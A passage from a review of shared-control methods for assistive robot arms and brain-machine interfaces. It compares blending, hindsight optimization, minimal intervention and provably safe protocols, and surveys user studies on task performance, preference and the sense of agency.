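Suppose the machine also keeps a second path, 8 cm to the left, with a probability of 0.4 against 0.6 for the path on the right. The best score on each side is that path's probability times exp(−d²/2(γ + v)), where d is the distance between the machine's path and the one the woman is steering. The left side scores about 160,000 times higher because the right-hand path is so far from the one she is steering. The gripper therefore passes 8.5 cm to the left, which is safe and close to her command.

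### What the suboptimality result assumes

Trautman proves that blending is in general suboptimal for agreement, safety and efficiency taken together if the model of either the person or the machine has more than one peak. This is common, for example when the machine has two good routes around an obstacle or the person's commands fit two different intentions.

"Suboptimal" here means the blend doesn't score highest in the joint model. That matters in practice only if the model is accurate. If the computer had overlooked the left-hand route in the example, the joint method would also have sent the gripper 5 cm to the right and into the bottle. The proof also doesn't establish how large the loss is, and Trautman did no experiments.

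The result has exceptions. Trautman acknowledges that blending is optimal when the person's and the machine's top-ranked paths are close together. Trautman also claims that the result holds for any definition of agreement, which is slightly too strong. If the agreement term ignored the person, the joint method would pick the machine's top-ranked path, which is the same as blending with α = 1.

A better arbitration rule could also have avoided the bottle by choosing a weight of 0.075, which puts the gripper at the same 8.5 cm to the left. But to choose that weight, the rule would have to take the left-hand route into account, and a rule based only on confidence in the goal doesn't. For whole paths with many turns, the best compromise may not be an average of the two preferred paths at any weight.

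### Using the same command twice

Many blending systems infer the person's goal from her commands, plan a movement toward it, and then average that movement with her latest command. Trautman objects that this uses the same data twice. Suppose the woman's hand jerks to the right. The right-hand cup now looks more likely to be her goal, so the planned movement turns right, and averaging in the jerk also pushes the gripper right. If the weight in the average depends on confidence in the goal, the jerk can change the weight too.

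Trautman's alternative is to take several guesses about what she wants, work out how good each machine path would be under each guess, and weight each result by the probability of that guess. The machine takes the path with the highest total and does not average it with her command afterward. As the number of guesses grows, this approaches the full joint model.

The objection is statistically correct, but it has limited importance for practical systems. Counting evidence twice is a mistake when both uses estimate the same thing. In blending, the second use instead lets the user move the arm even when the computer has guessed wrong.

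The same double use appears in hindsight optimization, the main alternative to blending, which Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) introduced in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) inspected a public version of the program in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. That version uses the person's commands to estimate her goal and also adds her current command to the machine's. Both uses follow from the single aim of keeping down the expected cost of reaching her goal and the disagreement with her command, so a command can be both evidence and an instruction without contradiction.

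The objection undermines the idea that a weight computed from confidence is statistically correct. Designers who tune the weight by trial and error probably compensate for some of the double counting without knowing it. They would have to retune it for someone whose commands were much noisier.

### Choosing a route jointly

A simpler fix for the bottle problem is a collision guard, which blocks any human command that looks unsafe. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that a guard fails when the person has information the machine lacks. In one thought experiment, a robot is in a hallway full of people waiting for an elevator. Its operator hears the elevator coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead toward a service elevator. The guard detects a crowd in the robot's path and blocks the command, and the robot ends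 up caught between the people and the elevator they are boarding. Similarly, a car with a guard might never merge into heavy traffic, even if the driver has made eye contact with someone who is letting them in.

The joint method handles these cases by keeping unlikely routes as options. The operator's command raises the score of the route through the crowd until that route scores highest. If a startled driver jerks the wheel toward oncoming traffic, the car has no safe route in that direction, so it doesn't follow the command. But this works only if the machine's options include the route the person has in mind. A car that detected no possible gap in the traffic would stay where it was, however clearly the driver signaled.

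The number of combinations can also get large. If the person has 10 possible intentions and the machine has 3, there are 30 pairs. In *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, Trautman (2017) found a way to reduce the number of pairs to the smaller of the two numbers, here 3, because pairs in which the two sides would block each other get almost no weight.

Joint choice requires a model that assigns probabilities to what the person might do next, and the model must account for what she really wants. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a failure of a related method that infers the goal from a fixed list. The robot's list included a notepad and a roll of tape, but the user wanted to open a drawer next to the notepad. The robot assigned a higher and higher probability to the notepad. The user kept steering toward the drawer and the robot kept resisting, so neither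 made progress.

*Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) describes a probabilistic method that can represent several intentions at once, and compares it with direct control and hindsight optimization on 12 real grasping tasks. In four tasks that the paper illustrates in detail, the robot spent much of the time in an automatic mode, so users gave fewer commands. This saves users effort, but it also gives the robot less evidence when it has inferred the wrong intention.

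### Changing the command as little as possible

Another approach, which engineers call minimal intervention, is to follow the person's command unless it's dangerous, and then make the smallest change that keeps the robot safe. If the woman steers 10 cm to the left of the bottle, her command goes through unchanged. If she steers only 3 cm to the left, the controller moves the path out to 6 cm. Because the controller only allows safe commands, it can't steer the robot into the bottle the way averaging can.

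Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, tested a version that doesn't try to guess the person's goal. Many times a second, the computer simulates where about 10,000 possible commands would lead over a short period. It discards those that end in a crash and carries out the remaining command that is closest to the user's. Twenty people used it to drive a simulated race car and a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot. They could go wherever they liked, as long as the car stayed on the road and the robot stayed upright. In both simulations, they stayed safe more often and for longer with the computer's help. They also preferred having the help and reported little frustration.

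When a command is safe, the controller should hardly change it. For the balancing robot, whose command is a single number from −1 to 1, the change is at most about 0.0001. Broad and colleagues give a similar figure for the car, 0.0002, but this looks much too small. The car's command has three parts, and a grid of 10,120 samples has at most a few dozen settings for each part, so the nearest setting could be a few hundredths away from the original command.

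The safety guarantee depends on accurate predictions of how the machine will move. Broad and colleagues chose to learn their model of this movement from data to show that the method works even when nobody has written down the machine's physics. To allow for wrong predictions, they added a safety margin around obstacles and tuned it by hand.

The method needs no model of the person's goal, but to predict whether a command is safe, it assumes that she will keep giving nearly the same command for the whole period. It can therefore block someone who means to drive toward the edge of the road and turn at the last moment. The guard in Trautman's elevator example has the same weakness, since minimal intervention also overrules a person who correctly expects an obstacle to move.

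Oh and colleagues adjust the person's command more gradually. Their controller stretches it in some directions and shrinks it in others, depending on how sharply the robot's own policy changes nearby. In open space the person keeps most of the control, while near an obstacle the controller turns the command toward one direction. The method has no hard safety limit, and it assumes that each command points the way the person wants to go, even when the command is a mistake.

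### Proving that a blend meets a specification

A designer can also specify how safe the combined system must be and then compute a blend that meets that requirement. In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) did this for a simulated wheelchair crossing a room while a robotic vacuum cleaner moved around. The room was an 8-by-8 grid, and the wheelchair had to reach the exit without a collision at least 70% of the time.

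Five people steered the wheelchair, and the computer used their commands to estimate each person's strategy, meaning the probability that they would go left, right, up or down in each situation. One participant's estimated strategy succeeded with a probability of 0.546, compared with 0.906 for the computer's own strategy and 0.747 for the blend. The blend averages the probabilities of moves, not the moves themselves. If the person would go left and the computer would go right, the wheelchair goes left or right at random, but never straight ahead.

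*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) then gave a way to compute the smallest change to the person's strategy that meets the requirement. The method sets a limit on how much any probability may change and checks whether a strategy within that limit meets the requirement. If one does, it lowers the limit and checks again; if not, it raises the limit. In the wheelchair task, no probability had to change by more than about 0.03, compared with up to 0.15 under an earlier method.

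Stricter requirements leave less of the person's strategy intact. In a simulated drone patrol, the largest change to that strategy was 0.054 when the drone had to succeed 70% of the time and reach the next region in an average of 80 time steps. It was 0.598 when the drone had to succeed 90% of the time and average 20 steps.

These guarantees hold only if the person behaves as the learned strategy predicts. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that it takes 1,060 demonstrations to be 99% sure the estimated success rate is within 0.05 of the true one. They also assume the person is always trying to meet the requirement and doesn't change her behavior because of the help. The second assumption is doubtful. In the study by Broad and colleagues, people drove cautiously on their own, but with help some deliberately went to the edge of safety to see what the computer would do. If the woman in the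 wheelchair did the same, the 70% guarantee would no longer apply.

### An automated search for failures

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested Trautman's prediction with a program that searches for situations where a robot does badly. They simulated a robot arm with one object to reach and an obstacle in the way, then compared blending at α = 0.6 with hindsight optimization.

The program sorts its scenarios into a grid of cells by the sideways distance between the object and the obstacle, how far the simulated person strays from the ideal path, and whether the arm hits the obstacle. In each cell it keeps the scenario that took the longest. It then makes small changes to the saved scenarios to look for slower ones or fill empty cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran this search once, with 20,000 scenarios.

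Coverage is the percentage of cells in which the program found at least one scenario. It was 69% for blending and 47% for hindsight optimization. These are not failure rates, because half of the cells are for scenarios without a collision, and a robot that never hit anything could still have a coverage of 50%. For blending, at least 19 of the 69 percentage points come from collisions, so the program filled at least 38% of the collision cells. For hindsight optimization, the collision cells were nearly empty.

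The figures show that blending can crash in many different layouts, but not how often it would crash in ordinary use, because a single crash is enough to fill a cell and the program was searching for empty cells. Some of the crashes happened even though the simulated person steered almost perfectly, because the person and the machine were going around opposite sides of the obstacle, which is the failure Trautman predicted.

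The comparison is less informative about hindsight optimization because there was only one object to reach, so the goal was never uncertain. Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that hindsight optimization then behaves like the "aggressive" form of blending, in which the machine has full control. The test therefore compared a shared command with a machine that had the obstacle's position and steered around it alone. It doesn't show that hindsight optimization can avoid obstacles while a person is also influencing the path.

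In the scenarios without a collision, the average time was 7.95 seconds for blending and 6.70 seconds for hindsight optimization. Both figures come from the slowest scenario in each cell, so neither is a typical time. Blending was slower partly because opposing commands canceled out.

Hindsight optimization showed a different weakness in the same paper's main experiments, which had no obstacle but required the robot to infer which of two or three bottles the person wanted. If one bottle stood behind the other and the simulated person wanted the far one, the robot could get stuck at the near one, even when the person's steering was almost perfect. As the gripper approached the near bottle, the computer assigned a high probability to that bottle being the goal, and its command canceled out the person's. A real user could have overcome the robot's command by pushing as hard as possible toward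 the far bottle.

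## Performance and preference in assistive robot experiments

Simulations can show collisions, but not whether people get tired of steering or dislike the robot. Experiments with real people usually measure task time, user effort, and which system the user prefers. Help from the machine generally reduces effort and often saves time, but whether people prefer it is much less predictable.

### Less effort, but no more satisfaction

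An early study with disabled users compared teleoperation with full automation but didn't test blending. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues described it in 2010 in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. The ten participants had injured their spinal cords at the neck, on average about 17 years earlier, and most couldn't pick up any of the study's six household objects without help.

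The researchers divided them at random into two groups. People in the manual group moved and turned the gripper of a robot arm themselves. People in the automatic group used a simple form of act mode: they clicked on an object in the camera picture, and the arm moved to it and grabbed it. Each person came in once a week for three weeks, for an hour or two, and fetched objects from a shelf at countertop height and from another near the floor. The low shelf slowed the manual group, partly because the gripper blocked their view of the object, but it made no significant difference to the automatic group.

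Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012) reported in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* that by the end of the three weeks, the manual and automatic groups took about as long as each other to fetch an object. The manual group had become much faster with practice. The automatic group still needed significantly less effort, but its satisfaction with the robot wasn't correspondingly higher. The questionnaire covered how competent the robot made people feel, among other things, so the manual group may have gained some satisfaction from learning a difficult skill.

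Dragan and Srinivasa cite this work as evidence that users prefer more control, as do Javdani and colleagues. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because each participant used only one of the two modes and so couldn't compare them. With ten people split between two groups, the researchers could also easily have missed a real difference in satisfaction. The experiment does show that a robot can save disabled people a lot of effort without making them noticeably happier with it.

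### When the robot guesses wrong

Other researchers had found that people did better when the robot took over more of the work. Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that the results differed because the studies used different tasks. If a task is easy, help saves little time, and people have no reason to give up control.

In their 2012 experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students control a robot by moving their own arms in front of a camera. The students had to grasp the farther of two objects, which was easy to reach in some trials and hard in others. In half of the trials the robot headed for the correct object from the start, and in the other half it headed for whichever object was closest to the student's arm, which at first was the wrong one. Each student did every version of the task twice, once with the "timid" weight, which never gives the robot full control, and once with the "aggressive"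 weight, which can hand control over entirely.

When the task was hard and the robot guessed correctly, every student was faster with the aggressive version and preferred it. When the robot guessed wrong, the timid version was faster and the students clearly preferred it, whether the task was easy or hard. On easy tasks with a correct guess, the two versions took about the same time and opinions were split. Some students chose the timid version even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

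Overall, tasks took 19.4 seconds longer with aggressive help, which is a lot when the average task took about 28 seconds. But Dragan and Srinivasa made the robot guess wrong half of the time, and aggressive help would have looked much better if the robot had rarely been wrong.

Mistakes also caused problems beyond the trials in which they happened. After seeing the robot go for the wrong object, students said they no longer trusted the aggressive version, and they couldn't tell from its movements whether it was right. A robot that is wrong one time in ten might therefore make people wary even when it is right, although eight students are far too few to measure that.

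Time and preference had a correlation of 0.66, so differences in speed accounted for about 44% of the variation in people's preferences. A 2013 follow-up study by Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

*Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control* gives some further support to the idea that difficulty matters. It reports that partly automated control was significantly faster than manual control for turning knobs, picking up a ball and grasping a bottle, all of which require fine movements.

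The wrong guesses in the 2012 experiment were fairly mild, because the robot also headed for the correct object once the student's arm got closer to it. In 2025, Belsare and colleagues tested a more persistent error with 18 volunteers from a university campus. The volunteers used a joystick to control an arm in three ways: by teleoperation, by blending with a list of goals supplied by the researchers, and by blending with goals that the arm found through its own camera. The researchers call the camera version VOSA, for vision-only shared autonomy.

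In one task, the volunteers had to reach between two objects and grasp a third one behind them. The supplied list contained only the two objects in front. With that list, the arm kept pulling toward one or the other, and one person thought that it was stuck in an infinite loop. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Teleoperation | Blending, incomplete list | Blending, goals from camera |
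|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Trust | 4.3 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Feeling in control | 5.8 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

Most people preferred the camera version, 38% preferred teleoperation, and nobody preferred blending with the incomplete list of goals. The two blended versions combined the commands in the same way and had the same limit on the weight given to the machine's commands, so the large gap between them came entirely from which goals the computer considered. A test of blending can therefore succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with how the commands are combined.

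Despite their frustration, only one of the 18 people failed the task with the incomplete list. Belsare and colleagues credit the limit of 0.8 on the machine's weight, which let people overcome its assistance and get past the two objects. The task was also deliberately easy to do by teleoperation, which made it an especially unfavorable test for faulty assistance.

Blending did better in the other two tasks. In one, people moved two objects onto pedestals, and the supplied list was complete. Both blended versions needed much less joystick input than teleoperation, and the camera version was significantly faster. Preferences were still split almost evenly, with equal numbers choosing teleoperation and the camera version, and slightly more choosing the version with the complete list. In the other task, people put bottles on a shelf while someone else kept unloading more onto the table. Both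 blended versions saved time and input, and most people preferred the camera version.

### Faster help that people didn't clearly prefer

In 2015, Javdani and colleagues compared two ways of sharing control, simple blending and hindsight optimization. Hindsight optimization helps with all the likely goals at once instead of waiting for one to stand out. They expected people to prefer whichever system was faster. They recruited ten people, nine of them men and all with experience in robotics. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each system. The recorded trials did not include teleoperation or full automation.

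People were significantly faster with hindsight optimization and used significantly less joystick input. This was partly because hindsight optimization started helping immediately, while the blending system gave no help until the hand was close to an object.

Participants then said which system they preferred, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.90. When they rated how much they would like to use each system, blending scored 4.90 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.10. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that people prefer blending. It does make it unlikely that they strongly preferred the faster system, which Javdani and colleagues had predicted.

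People felt more in control with blending. The gap was smaller when they were asked whether the robot did what they wanted, so some apparently got the movement they wanted without feeling that they had produced it.

The recorded commands suggest one reason for the disagreement. Some people who liked hindsight optimization changed how they worked, letting the robot do most of the reaching and giving it only an occasional push toward the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which was taking a different route from theirs. At least one of them was still faster with hindsight optimization. Another participant had learned to work faster with it but still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

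Some participants thought they might come to like it with more practice. They had only a short training session and three recorded trials with each system, so this is quite possible.

People did prefer hindsight optimization in a harder task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), they used a robot arm with a fork to pick up a bite of food from a plate. The joystick had only two axes, so they had to switch between three modes. Hindsight optimization was again faster and needed less input. People said the most useful help came early, when the robot turned the fork the right way and moved it toward the food before it had identified which bite they wanted. That was the slowest part of the task to do with the joystick.

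This was a fairly weak test of blending, though. The blending system waited until it was confident about which bite the person wanted. Because several bites were close together, it took an average of 29.4 seconds to start helping and helped for only 31% of the time. So for most of the task, people were comparing hindsight optimization with teleoperation through an awkward joystick. A blending rule that gave some help at lower confidence might have done better.

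The joystick experiments suggest that people will give up control if they get enough in return. They did so for the hard grasps in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment and for the feeding task. When the help saved only a few seconds on a simple grasp, many preferred to keep steering. Gopinath and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people tolerated losing control only when their performance improved significantly.

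### People who would rather steer

Some people want very little help, however good it is. Three of the 18 volunteers in the study by Belsare and colleagues preferred teleoperation in every task, even the one where the robot had a complete list of goals. Their trust in teleoperation averaged 6.0 out of 7, compared with 3.8 and 4.0 for the two blended versions. They also used the joystick more than the average participant in every task. It's hard to tell whether they kept pushing the joystick because they didn't trust the help, or lost trust in the help because they kept pushing and the arm resisted.

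One answer is to let each person choose how much help they get. Gopinath and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Participants used a robot arm to reach for objects, grasp them and scoop, and could ask for more or less help between tasks. The experiment therefore compared different amounts of blending, including none.

All 17 participants settled on a level of assistance they were happy with. Some chose to keep more control even though they performed worse as a result. A designer who set the weight to minimize time would have given those participants more help than they wanted.

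Everyone settled on a level of help, which Gopinath and colleagues take as a sign that each person has an optimal one. This is weak evidence, because people also stop adjusting a setting when it's good enough or when they get bored. The procedure also encouraged settling, because its steps shrank when people went back and forth. A more convincing test would start the same person once from a high level of help and once from a low one, and check whether she settled on the same level both times.

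Feeding is riskier, because the robot brings a fork to the user's face. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues studied the preferences of people with mobility impairments in *Is more autonomy always better?* (2020). *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) cites this and another paper for the finding that people with little control over a robot worry about safety and lose trust in it after seeing it fail. Dragan and Srinivasa's students reacted similarly to a robot that only reached for objects on a table.

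### When the person's own commands are unreliable

A joystick command usually matches what the person meant at least roughly, but a command decoded from brain signals often doesn't, so the machine has much more to correct.

*Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reports on two people who were paralyzed in all four limbs and had electrodes implanted in their brains. One was a 54-year-old woman whose implants were 31 months old. She had once controlled ten separate movements of a robot arm, but her signals had deteriorated, and she could now control only four: three directions and the grip. The other was a 28-year-old man whose electrodes were mostly in an area that handles touch, which is poorly suited to controlling movement.

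The study compared blending with brain control alone. With blending, the person had full control until the hand entered a cone extending 25 cm from an object. Inside the cone, the machine's weight rose from almost 0 to 0.999 as the hand approached the right position for a grasp. The person could regain full control by steering out of the cone, and the hand closed around the object only when she commanded it to.

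The task was to pick up a cube and put it on top of a box within two minutes. The woman succeeded in 28 of 36 attempts with blending and in 8 of 36 without it. The man succeeded in 11 of 24 with blending and never without it. On a scale from 1 to 10, both rated the difficulty at about 8 without help and a little over 4 with it. The researchers didn't say when the help was on, but both could tell, so their ratings may partly reflect their expectations.

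Most of the improvement came just before the grasp. In the woman's successful attempts, the hand typically traveled 2.04 meters without help before the first try at grasping the cube, and 0.70 meters with help. The machine no longer steered once she was carrying the cube, and from then on the paths were about equally long with and without help. The participants had full control for about half of each successful attempt with blending.

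In another test, the man had to lift one of two cubes 10 cm apart, and the computer wasn't told which one. He lifted the correct cube in 22 of 24 attempts with blending and in 11 of 24 without it, and his typical time fell from 26.3 seconds to 8.3. He lifted the wrong cube only once. This is good evidence that blending can help someone carry out his own choice, rather than just pulling him to the nearest object, but it comes from one person in one session.

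Downey and colleagues chose blending because earlier systems completed the grasp automatically once the user had selected an object, and the user couldn't intervene. They didn't compare their own system with one of these. A robot that fetched the selected cube on its own might have succeeded even more often, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit required blending the user's commands with the AI's.

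More recent systems avoid surgery by recording brain activity through a cap of electrodes on the scalp, which gives much noisier signals. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), three healthy people and one man with paralyzed legs used a cap to move a cursor to one of eight on-screen targets. An AI copilot estimated which target the person wanted and continuously adjusted the cursor's movement, which is a form of blending.

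With the copilot, the healthy participants hit about 2.3 times as many targets per minute, and the man with paralyzed legs hit 4.3 times as many. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, his improvement is 3.9 times. The time to first reach a target didn't change significantly, but the median time to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. As with the robot hand, people could get close on their own but needed help with the last part.

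The same researchers also built a copilot for a robot arm, but it uses a handoff. The person steers the arm until it comes within about 2.5 cm of a block, then the copilot takes over and picks the block up. It takes over again near a marked spot to put the block down. The man with paralyzed legs never managed to move the right block to the right spot without the copilot. With it, he placed 93% of the blocks correctly in a longer task with four blocks. He typically needed 392 seconds to place all four, compared with 136 for the healthy participants.

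Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* applies the figure of "almost four times" to both moving a cursor and operating a robotic arm, but the figure comes from the cursor task alone. It is evidence for blending, but from a task in which the person's goal was always one of eight targets the copilot had trained on.

### Why 80% against 66.7% says little about blending

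*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports results that appear to directly favor sharing control. Fifteen pairs of healthy adults, with each person controlling one robot in a simulated kitchen, had ten minutes to serve themselves the right food and drink. The pairs succeeded in 80% of trials with "shared autonomy", 66.7% with full automation and 13.3% when they had to do the steering themselves.

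These percentages correspond to 12, 10 and 2 pairs out of 15. Both of the more automated versions were clearly better than steering, but the two-pair difference between them isn't statistically significant. An experiment with separate groups would need roughly 170 pairs in each to detect a difference of that size reliably.

The versions also used different controls. With shared autonomy, people chose a place or an object by looking at it, using an eye tracker. They then imagined moving their left or right hand to tell the robot whether to pick the object up or put it down. If the computer misread the brain signal, they could clench their jaw to switch to the other option. With full automation, they chose each item by imagined movement alone and could not cancel a mistake.

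In separate tests, the software identified the imagined movement correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It must have done better in the kitchen, where it waited for three identical readings in a row. A pair succeeded only if all four choices were right, so a success rate of two thirds implies that each choice was right about 90% of the time. No pair ran out of time with full automation, so all five failures were deliveries of the wrong item. An eye tracker would probably have prevented some of them, and according to the paper, the gap might have changed if full automation had used one.

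Neither version blended human and robot commands. With shared autonomy, the person picked the next step and the robot carried it out alone, so control passed back and forth. The other version had a single, larger handoff.

Full automation was much faster and took much less effort than shared autonomy or steering. Pairs took an average of 151 seconds with full automation, 425 seconds with shared autonomy and 483 seconds when steering. Giving each command successfully took 250 seconds when steering, 143 with shared autonomy and 17 with full automation. Most people preferred full automation for routine tasks, though they wanted more feedback and a way to step in. This fits the pattern from the joystick studies, since giving up control saved people several minutes of concentrating on imaginary hand movements.

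### Who took part, and for how long

The studies by Kim, Dragan, Javdani, Gopinath, Downey, Belsare and Lee and their colleagues, plus the simulated kitchen study, had 99 participants, not counting the feeding experiments and the 2013 follow-up. Seventeen of the participants had disabilities. Ten of the 17 were in Kim's study, which didn't test blending, so only seven disabled people used a blended system. One of the seven was the man in Lee's study, whose mid-back injury would have left his arms unaffected.

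Healthy volunteers are a poor substitute for people who need the arm, and it isn't obvious which way they skew the results. They can usually steer well without help, so they gain less from it than someone who can barely move a joystick. But they also give up control only during the experiment, while someone who uses the arm every day gives it up every day. Gopinath and colleagues argue that people with severe impairments rely more on the automation and are also less able to adapt when its designers have made an arbitrary or bad choice.

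Most of the joystick experiments lasted a single session. Belsare's took 48 minutes on average, for three tasks and three systems. In Kim's study, disabled users practiced for three weeks, during which the manual group became as fast as the automatic group. If the experiment had ended after the first session, automation would probably have looked considerably faster. Some of Javdani's participants began to like the unfamiliar system as they got used to it. Short experiments may therefore overstate how much time assistance saves and understate how much people could come to like it.

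The goals were also easier to identify than they would be at home. Javdani's robot had three objects to consider, and Gopinath's objects stood in fixed positions that the researchers had given to the computer. Downey's system matched camera images to a library of known objects, with the best hand positions already worked out. Belsare's camera version found the objects itself but still started with a list of the places where people could put them down. When the researchers removed one object from a list of three, blending went from a modest help to worse than no help.

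## Measurements of the feeling of control

Several volunteers in the joystick experiments accepted slower work because they felt more in control. Psychologists have studied this feeling, called the sense of agency, mostly with key presses and dots on a screen, and a few robotics researchers have applied the same methods to blended control. Asking people how much control they felt is much easier than measuring how much they had, so it matters whether the two are correlated.

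### What produces the feeling

The best-known explanation of the feeling of control is the comparator model. When a person acts, her brain predicts what she is about to see and feel, then compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, she feels that she caused the event, and the feeling weakens if they differ. Suppose the woman with the cup pushes her joystick straight ahead and the computer turns the gripper 45 degrees to the right. According to the model, she should feel less in control because she expected the gripper to go straight.

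Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, argue that the model explains people's control of their own bodies better than their control of other things. In one experiment they describe, people felt some control over another person's movements after hearing instructions that described those movements in advance. They had sent no command to their own muscles, which the comparator needs. Wen and colleagues suggest that a driver in a partly automated car makes a higher-level comparison between what the car does and what she intends. If so, the gripper's turn might not reduce the woman's sense of agency at all, provided the cup was on the right.

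Blending departs from a person's command in order to serve her intention, so the two comparisons can give opposite results. This helps explain why experiments on assistance and agency disagree.

### Ratings and intentional binding

The obvious way to measure people's sense of agency is to ask them to rate how much control they felt. These ratings are easy to collect, but Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice that a task has several versions tend to rate each one differently, even if their sense of agency doesn't change.

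Intentional binding is an indirect measure based on people's tendency to judge the delay between an action and its effect as shorter than it was when they deliberately caused the effect. In the original procedure, participants watched a clock hand that went around once every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed a quarter of a second later. They reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. The press seemed to happen later than it did, and the tone earlier. To measure the shift, researchers compared these reports with reports of a press that caused no tone and a tone that nobody had caused.

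Many later experiments ask people to estimate the delay. This is less open to bias than a rating, but the estimates are noisy, so researchers must average many trials and can't use the method to follow a user's feelings from moment to moment. Psychologists also disagree about what it measures. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) cites evidence that the interval between any cause and its effect can seem shorter, even without an intentional action. Stronger binding might therefore show only that someone perceived a causal link.

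### A robot arm at five settings

Collier and colleagues tested how agency changes with the arbitration weight. Their 24 participants, most aged 30 or under, steered a robot arm toward a small can of tomato paste. The computer had the can as its goal, and its command always pointed straight at the correct grasp position. The arm's direction blended the two commands, but the joystick set its speed, so even at α = 1 the arm moved only while the participant was pushing the joystick.

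Each person grasped the can ten times, in five pairs, without knowing the blending weight. After each pair, the researchers asked which grasp had involved more help. People could usually tell when the weights differed by 0.2 or more, but most reported no difference when they differed by 0.1.

The participants also rated the second grasp in each pair on four statements, including whether the arm had obeyed their will and whether they had caused the movement they saw. Over the five pairs, these grasps covered weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in random order. Ratings on all four statements fell as the machine's share rose, and most of the change seems to have come in the middle of the range.

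The procedure may have exaggerated the fall. People had just been judging which grasp involved more help, so they were paying attention to what the researchers were varying. Wen and colleagues expect people to spread out their ratings in that situation.

Collier and colleagues also compared agency with the length of the arm's path, counting a shorter path as better performance. Longer paths were associated with higher agency ratings, with a correlation of 0.52 (about 27% shared variance), which they describe as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. But the calculation pools all five weights, and a higher weight both straightens the path and lowers the ratings. The weight could therefore explain the entire correlation, in which case taking a longer path would not itself increase agency. Some grasps at high weights had nearly ideal paths and still scored above the middle of the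 agency scale.

### The disagreement angle

A robot that could estimate its user's sense of agency while she worked could reduce its help before she became unhappy with it. Collier and colleagues propose using the disagreement angle, which is the angle between the user's command and the command that the robot executes:

disagreement angle = arctan2(|executed × user's|, executed · user's)

The first term is the length of the cross product of the two commands, and the second is their dot product. Arctan2 turns these into an angle from 0 degrees, when the robot moves exactly the way the person is pushing, to 180 degrees, when it moves the opposite way.

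The angle depends on the weight and how much the two commands differ. At α = 0.75, it is 72 degrees if the computer commands an equally fast move at right angles to the woman's push, but less than 8 degrees if the two commands are 10 degrees apart. The computer can therefore have most of the control and produce very little disagreement.

In the experiment, larger average angles mostly occurred with agency ratings below the middle of the scale. The comparator model predicts this if people expect the arm to follow the joystick. Collier and colleagues suggest that the angle reflects the immediate, implicit feeling of agency rather than the considered judgment. However, they compared it only with questionnaire answers, which measure the judgment. They would need an implicit measure such as intentional binding to test this.

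The angle also wouldn't measure effective control. If the woman and the computer both steer toward the cup, the angle is 0 at every weight, including α = 1, where her steering has no effect. The angle would reveal her loss of control only once she tried to go somewhere else.

### What people did with a dial

In the second half of the study, participants could set α themselves with a dial, before or during each grasp. The tasks were to pick up a thin water bottle, which was easy, and a golf ball on a tee, which required more precise alignment. Collier and colleagues told participants that speed didn't matter.

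In 53.6% of the 192 trials, the average weight was at or near 0.5. This may not reflect a preference for an equal split, because the dial started at 0.5 and nobody moved it during the grasp in two thirds of the trials. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced people, and that working a dial and a joystick together may have been too much trouble. Only 15.6% of trials included a change big enough for people to notice.

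The trials away from the starting value are more informative. In 20.3% of trials the average weight was around 1, and in 4.7% it was around 0, so people chose full machine steering about four times as often as none. The same people had rated their agency lowest at α = 1. With a robot that always knew the goal, some were evidently willing to give up the feeling of control even when they had no reason to hurry.

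### Other experiments in which help lowered agency

Morita, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditory Feedback for Enhanced Sense of Agency in Shared Control*, found a similar decline with a virtual gripper. Ten male students wore a virtual-reality headset and moved a hand controller to keep the gripper around a small, moving cube. The gripper's position was a weighted average of the hand's position and the cube's, with six weights from 0 to 1. As the machine's share increased, the students felt less in control of the gripper, though they thought it matched the cube better.

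*Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments on interfaces made of small robotic modules. The researchers compared nine levels of assistance that differed in how autonomous the system was and how the modules coordinated. Here too, agency fell as assistance increased, whether the task was easy or hard. People who prefer more help on hard tasks, as Dragan and Srinivasa's students did when the robot guessed correctly, may therefore be giving up some agency to get it.

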